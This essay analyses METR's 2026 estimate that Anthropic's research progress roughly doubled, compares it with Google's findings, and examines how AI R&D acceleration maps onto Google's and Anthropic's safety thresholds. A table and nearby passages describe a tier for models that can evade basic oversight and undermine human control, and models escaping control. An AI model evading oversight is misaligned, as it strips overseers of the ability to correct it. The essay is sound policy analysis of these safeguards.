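According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

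Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never tried the unreleased models and didn't ask to. It worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

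METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes a company's redactions. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has less freedom than an inspector with a legal right of entry.

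### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

Most of the public evidence is a trend line, as it is at Google. Anthropic keeps AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR gives a wider range for its overall conclusion and would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or to 3. This range is a judgment based partly on evidence METR couldn't publish. The narrower interval is calculated only from the error in each model's score, so it leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions about difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

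That spread comes from the same problem of scale that affects Google's index. Under the assumption that gives 1.1, Anthropic would look almost as steady as Google.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make 1.9 more accurate. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

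Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like an acceleration. All this makes the 1.9 figure much less certain than the headlines suggested. The trend line alone would justify believing that Anthropic had sped up, but not any particular estimate of how much.

### One jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's released models, taken alone, fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress at about the old pace before and after it. Mowshowitz replies that a single jump doesn't explain the data once the unreleased models are included. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, to place it on the same timeline as the released ones. After Mythos, the later internal models kept improving faster than the old trend. The newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9. The estimate had been about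 1.7 in an earlier system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models.

The reply works against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a milder acceleration. In a pair of comments on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69.

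The trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year. The past year's gain could also have come from a pace 1.63 times the old one, or about 25 points a year, plus a one-time jump of 4 points. In that case, Anthropic would gain about 25 points next year instead of 29, unless there was another jump.

Two of the internal models may also add little evidence. Each has the same date as a released model and differs from it by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model, which would make their scores closer to repeated measurements than to new evidence about the trend. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right about the current pace, but thinks the doubling is recent and the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

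Even 1.5 is more than some well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes METR's result slightly more credible, because people are less likely to bias their work toward a result they didn't expect. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that so many people were surprised, since the companies had been describing the same thing for months.

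### Separating AI from computing power

METR wrote that it was confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training compute was already growing during the baseline period, so the old trend includes the effect of ordinary growth. Compute could explain a doubled pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR had the internal records to check whether it had.

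In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains what follows if it did not. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted report. Cotra says a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A method that gets the same result from half the chips is therefore equivalent to doubling the compute.

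Suppose that in a normal year extra chips add two doublings and better methods add four, for a total of six. At twice the pace, the total is twelve. If chips still add two, methods have to add ten, two and a half times as many as before. If chips and methods had each added three of the original six, methods would now have to add nine, or three times as many. So doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

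Cotra then estimates the researcher uplift, meaning how much faster the researchers would have to work. If labor and chips for experiments matter equally and the chip supply keeps to its old trend, the uplift has to be the square of the improvement in methods. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses an improvement of 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is an uplift of about 10.

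This is far above the uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa, also at METR, estimated from Anthropic's code output. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That happens to match METR's result with all developers' models included but is well short of a doubling. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers a lot in ways that don't show up as code, or AI has contributed less than METR thinks, or the pace has not quite doubled.

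In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, an even higher number than Cotra's. Cotra notes how closely this agrees with the estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Ruling out training compute still leaves several possible causes other than AI, such as more chips for experiments. METR's published statement is about training compute, although its records may have covered both. If experiments also got twice the computing power that the old trend would have given them, then under Greenblatt's formula an uplift of only about 3, instead of 5.3, would double overall progress.

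Hiring is another possible explanation. Of the 11 researchers dprkay counted as quoted in METR's assessment, one called hiring the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest. As with chips, steady hiring is part of the old trend, so hiring could explain an acceleration only if the company hired faster or hired better people than before. Headcount doesn't measure the second.

METR concluded that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on how large it was.

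One interview that Brinsa recounts shows how AI could have had this effect. Writing the code for a new idea used to take a day or two, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI they try far more ideas, a gain that Amdahl's law doesn't account for. How much this helps depends on how good the ideas they used to skip were.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most consequential findings, because many people expect scarce chips or slow human decisions to stop runaway acceleration before it gets far. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the details. Readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered, or whether it found them to be distant or merely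 not yet a problem.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon. This agrees with Google's second finding, that AI is automating parts of the work but people remain involved. METR still thinks progress has doubled, so a laboratory can apparently speed up a great deal before AI can do the research without people.

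Besides the material on bottlenecks, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details of its forecasts. METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument in public and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

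The reason is plausible. If Anthropic found a better way to train models, a rival might learn where to look just from a chart of the method's effect. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was sensitive.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. Some of the redacted material also points away from AI, since it includes one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration, described only as a factor other than AI.

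Brinsa gives an example of how much a public version can leave out without being false. In the report it published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two, which a reader could easily have taken to mean 1.3. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

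### Why the two results differ

The table sets out how the two assessments were made.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The company itself | METR, using the company's data |
| Index | General Capability Index | AECI |
| Models | Released ones, as far as is known | Released and unreleased |
| Period | One trend since late 2024 | The year since October 2025, compared with the 19 months before |
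| Code written by AI | Over 75% | Over 80% |
| Pace of progress | Steady, with Argon slightly ahead | About 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| Main cause given for faster progress | Computing power and investment | AI |

The choice of assessor probably affected the wording more than the numbers. At Anthropic, the company's private estimate and METR's were nearly the same. An outside review at Google might therefore change "no significant acceleration" to "perhaps 20%", but it would be surprising if it found that the pace had doubled.

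Differences between the indexes could explain much more of the disagreement. METR's results for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about difficulty, and that range covers almost the whole disagreement. The mix of benchmarks may also matter, since an index with more programming tasks would show more of any speed-up in programming. Google's index covers 123 models, probably including many from other companies. If so, the fairest comparison is with METR's 1.4, not 1.9.

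The two baselines also start at different times. METR's starts in March 2024, before reasoning models, in a period when progress across the industry was slower, according to Epoch AI. Google's trend starts in late 2024. Suppose Anthropic's pace was half as fast for the first 7 of METR's 19 baseline months as it was for the other 12. The baseline average would then be about 82% of the pace at the end of the baseline, and a later pace of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.55 times the pace just before October 2025. The real effect could be larger or smaller, but METR's earlier start probably makes Anthropic's acceleration look bigger compared with Google's.

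Google's trend can also be split where METR split Anthropic's. By the figures in Lee's essay, Google's trend passed through about 1.8 in October 2025, and Argon scored 3.3 a year later. That gain of 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 at the old pace, means Google's progress was about 1.25 times as fast as before. This estimate depends heavily on one model's score, and Google has its own explanation for Argon's lead. But 1.25 at Google and 1.4 at Anthropic are much closer than "no acceleration" and "twice as fast", and with errors this large they could easily be the same.

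Unreleased models seem to matter less than one might expect. At Anthropic, the latest ones raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9. They could matter more at Google, which had released no large model for seven months before Argon. Changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it also distort the trend. If Google's staff got access to two models twelve months apart, and Google released the first after one month and the second after four, the releases would be fifteen months apart and progress would look 20% slower than it was. Google has not published the internal dates that would show whether anything like this happened.

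The two assessors also explained faster progress differently. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, then made a subjective guess about AI's share of the rest. Google attributed Argon's lead to computing power and investment, and the public figures don't show how it divided the credit. Its 1.25 is not an R&D speed-up if that explanation is right, but Google may have missed a small contribution from AI if it applied the explanation without checking. Either way, how the assessors assigned credit can't explain why Anthropic's scores rose faster.

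### How different the laboratories are

Some of the gap is probably real. The two companies report similar shares of AI-written code, so code share doesn't explain it. AI's ability to work without much guidance may explain it better. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

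Argon, released months later, succeeded in about half of its runs on Google RE-Bench. Nobody has checked whether Google's tasks are as hard as Anthropic's, so the comparison is very rough. Anthropic also produced its own figures and published them days after filing to go public, when it had a strong incentive to look impressive. Still, the figures fit Greenblatt's guess in April that AI was helping researchers at Google less than those at Anthropic, because Google's models were worse at coding.

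Google's models may also be less useful at work than their scores suggest. The day after Google announced Argon, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model had trouble in real-world use, which Google disputed. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with METR's suggestion that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. A laboratory whose models do better on tests than in research would score well on its index while getting less help from AI.

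Argon is also wordy. Artificial Analysis found that it produced more than twice as much output per task as GPT-6 Astra for the same overall score. That could mean longer waits for a researcher using it interactively, though it matters less if an agent runs overnight.

Timing may be the biggest difference. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos by the spring of 2026, while Google's previous large model was much weaker than Argon. Google's researchers could use Argon before its release, and some could use Claude, but it isn't clear how many did or for how long. If strong agents take some months to affect finished models, the effect would have appeared at Anthropic by October but not at Google. In that case, Google could have been right that its research had not yet sped up much, but it would be on the same path as Anthropic, about half a year behind.

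## What the finding means for safety thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 on 17 April, ties safeguards to levels of ability, two of which concern AI research. The framework is supposed to register the change if Google's research starts to speed up, as Anthropic's has. The finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration therefore helps determine how closely Google has to guard its models.

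### Google's levels for AI research

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which Google expects a heightened risk of severe harm unless it adds safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that would be significant but not severe. Three levels apply to AI research and to models that escape human control.

| Level | A model reaches it when | Recommended security |
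|---|---|---|
| Stealth and Situational Awareness (TCL) | it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control" | whatever Google judges adequate |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result of "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | level 3 |
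| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost | level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a policy research organization, and mainly concern theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Level 3 may include controls that stop any one person from getting at the weights alone. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and tighter security at data centers. Google recommends less than level 3 even for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends more security for models that could speed up AI research because someone who stole one could use it to build still more dangerous models.

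If a model reaches any of the three levels, Google must also assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. For a CCL, it must add a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the assessment before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes. At the TCL, Google repeats the assessment periodically and may have to monitor the model's written reasoning if internal use looks too risky.

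The deployment safeguards are conditions for release and high-risk internal use, "not further development", so a laboratory that crossed the acceleration level could keep speeding up its research. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies use for similar models. Under this clause, several companies could each justify weak security by pointing to the others, although strong security at one company does achieve little if its rivals leak the same abilities.

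### What Argon would have to do to reach them

Google says that models that are very good at AI research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, whether from misuse, misaligned models or wider disruption. The acceleration level covers the danger that AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to respond to. The automation level covers the danger that a laboratory with enough computing power could reach far stronger models quickly without needing its researchers.

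Google's two findings in October correspond closely to these two levels. If its research has not sped up significantly, no model has reached the acceleration level, and if people remain involved throughout the research, no model can yet replace just any team. These findings imply that Argon was below both CCLs. Its release isn't further evidence of this, because the framework lets Google release a model above a CCL if it judges the safeguards good enough.

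Both definitions are ambiguous. "Substantially" has no number attached. When Google's trend is split at October 2025, the later pace is about 1.25 times the earlier one, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is substantial. Google attributes Argon's lead to computing power, though, which wouldn't count. "Any team" could mean every team or at least one. Requiring every team fits the rationale for level 4 security better, because automating one small team that tunes software for chips wouldn't let a thief race ahead. If one team is enough, Google could reach the level years earlier.

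The two levels also leave a gap between them. Suppose AI did nine tenths of the research at Google while good ideas became harder to find, so that progress continued at the old rate. Neither level would apply, because the pace would be unchanged and people would still do a tenth of the work. Society would have as long as before to respond to each new model, but far fewer people would understand how the laboratory had made it.

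### The model's tests and the company's record

Google assesses Argon against the CCLs and the TCL in one section of the report and covers the company-wide evidence in the next, "Holistic Assessment of ML R&D Risks". People who test whether a model can help with weapons have to allow for attackers who try harder than they do. Google argues in the framework that this doesn't apply to AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into such research than Google does. It may therefore use its own research progress as evidence, alongside tests of the model.

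This is a sensible way to avoid relying entirely on benchmarks. If hundreds of researchers with strong incentives to go faster have used AI for months without a visible effect, that is better evidence than a score on 74 tasks. But researchers can try hard to speed up their work with AI and still not get the most out of it. If another laboratory is better at organizing its work around agents, Google's record understates what a stolen copy of its model could do there. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that laboratories may differ in this way, although Anthropic may simply have had better models.

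The company's record also provides little evidence about a new model. A model meets the acceleration level only if someone *has used* it to speed up AI progress, and Google has to assess a new model before its first external release. In October 2026, most of the research behind the trend predated Argon, so the first finding is mainly evidence about earlier models. The assessment of Argon itself had to rely mostly on the tests in the preceding section.

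Google's framework has a partial remedy called alert thresholds, which are supposed to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next full assessment. Google can base them on test results and expert judgment, and can test more often if progress is fast. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and plans a response. That response can be to move the threshold, if Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

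### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's rule has a number in it. Cotra describes the threshold in the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's framework. Anthropic reaches "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
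2. The cause is plausibly that AI is automating AI R&D, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Companies have legal reasons to mention every risk in such a filing, so Anthropic commits itself to little by saying "may". Cotra argues that Anthropic has already met the threshold, because METR found that the pace of progress had about doubled and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

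The second condition is easy to satisfy because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

The first condition is harder. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the past year with Anthropic's average pace over the previous 19 months, while the rule uses the fastest sustained pace. If the best stretch was 20% faster than the average, 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the best stretch. METR's conclusion is also limited to well-specified tasks, but the rule covers capabilities overall. However, the rule counts acceleration that Anthropic *expects*, so it could apply before the measured pace has doubled. Cotra's reading is defensible, but the published numbers don't establish it, because they put Anthropic near the threshold with a margin of error much wider than the gap.

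The same evidence would probably meet Google's acceleration level more easily. A pace 1.9 times the old one, mostly because of AI, fits any ordinary meaning of "substantially accelerating."

### The disagreement over the July models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on how the company's threshold for automated AI R&D has changed since the previous report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

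The rule Cotra describes instead compares current progress with an earlier pace. Suppose ideas had become so hard to find that, without AI, Anthropic's progress would have fallen to 80% of its old rate. If AI then doubled it, progress would be at 1.6 times the old rate, which would still be below a threshold based on the company's history. Conversely, a large increase in chips or staff could push the company past that threshold even if AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

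METR thought the July models posed little risk but had plausibly passed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. The dispute was over whether the warning should have been triggered. Anthropic's private estimate, just below two, was nearly the same as METR's.

When two careful groups disagree about whether the figure is above two, the rule needs to state how sure the company must be before it acts. METR's 95% interval for the trend ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval keeps the same proportions, a company that waits until the whole interval is above two won't act until the central estimate reaches about 2.5. A company that acts as soon as the interval includes two will act at about 1.4. This choice matters more than most of the policy's wording, and a company that doesn't make it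 in advance will have to make it when more depends on the answer.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that such thresholds bind companies in any case. Mowshowitz expects the company to rewrite a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. Anthropic's new wording on AI R&D seemed acceptable to Mowshowitz, though harder to parse than the old. Mowshowitz still wants companies to honor thresholds they have come to think are mistaken, because agreeing on them in advance is meant to guard against rationalizing under pressure to release.

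### How late a trend gives its warning

Even a company determined to honor its threshold can't detect an acceleration as soon as it begins. Google has only a few models a year to measure, and their scores are noisy, so a 50% rise in its pace would take about a year to distinguish from luck. The scores also lag behind the research, because each model reflects work done months earlier.

METR dated the start of Anthropic's faster pace to October 2025. Anthropic put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more in a system card in late September 2026, and METR published its estimate of 1.9 in November. Some of that delay may have arisen because the acceleration probably started small and grew, but reporting also adds to it. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's objection to it appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that period ended. At twice the old pace, a laboratory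 makes more than seven months of ordinary progress in sixteen weeks.

Brinsa argues that once models help build their successors, the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure is when oversight either happens or doesn't. In the simple runaway series, where the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the acceleration starts at month 12 and the series ends at month 24. If confirming the acceleration takes a year of data, the series will be ending by then, whereas confirming it in three months would leave nine months to respond. Real research won't halve its delays forever, but it could outpace a year-long measurement without doing so.

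Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would leave no time to wait for another year of scores. The argument depends mostly on the acceleration compounding, but a one-time doubling would not compound, and scarce chips might hold back a second doubling.

### The case for waiting

A rule based on measured acceleration has the advantage of responding to what people are worried about. Earlier signs are much easier to misread. AI wrote three quarters of the code at Google without a clear change in the pace of research, and Anthropic's staff thought AI made them 12 times faster when METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast overall as before. People using a threshold based on either number would have inferred a far larger acceleration than anyone measured.

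False alarms do harm beyond the work they cause. Google acknowledges that security at level 4 may slow innovation substantially, and a company that adopts it early could lose ground to a less careful rival that doesn't. After several alarms with no visible acceleration, people would stop taking them seriously or, as Mowshowitz predicts, raise the threshold.

Tests of individual abilities are also becoming less useful, because when every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can't separate a slightly better assistant from one that could run the laboratory. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had reached their ceiling by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic's report that month still called the risk from automated R&D "very low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk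 Report* (2026) notes that in August the company called the risk "low", and with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had reached their ceilings too.

### The case for acting on earlier signs

The main argument for acting earlier is that safeguards take time to put in place. Google can't isolate a model's weights or retrain its staff in new security procedures in the same week that a trend becomes statistically convincing, so it needs enough warning to finish these preparations before the danger arrives.

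In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) recommended that the company publish more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before the overall pace of research does. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration short of full automation. That complaint doesn't apply to Google's framework, which has a separate level for such acceleration.

An unreleased Anthropic model, called Model 2 in the August report, shows how a leading indicator might pick up a gain that barely registers on a general capability index. Mowshowitz reports that the model scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal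 work and put little effort into the general skills that the index measures.

One such jump is weak evidence, because the two Mythos models differ by 4.5 points on the same test despite being broadly similar. A further eight points could therefore partly be noise. But if companies increasingly keep specialized research models for themselves, a general index will capture less of what those models contribute to research.

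The record of early signs is mixed. Code output per person at Anthropic had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, which gave anyone who took the rise as a warning about ten months to prepare before METR reported that progress had doubled. At Google, AI's share of new code reached 75% in April 2026, but research had not clearly accelerated by October. Nobody will know whether that was a false alarm or an early warning until the models built on the summer's research are released.

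Several signs together should be more reliable than any one of them. If agents finish longer tasks, need less instruction and start to design experiments that researchers run, it becomes hard to attribute all three changes to wordy code or easy tests. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. This forecast is far too uncertain to justify the most expensive safeguards, but it is a good reason to find out how long they would take to build.

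A company can respond differently to the two kinds of evidence. Early signs could trigger steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as monthly measurements that include internal models, an outside review, and plans for better security. Measured acceleration, or a credible forecast of it, could then require more burdensome steps. Google's alert thresholds already allow for this, but the commitment would be stronger if Google published the numbers in advance and let someone outside the company object before changing them.

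A safety threshold could be based on the agents' share of pull requests. Suppose Google committed to an outside review once agents produced a third of them. If the share kept growing as fast as it did between April and September 2026, it would reach a third in about August 2027. If research sped up by half in the spring of 2027, the speedup might not be clear from the trend in released models until the spring of 2028.
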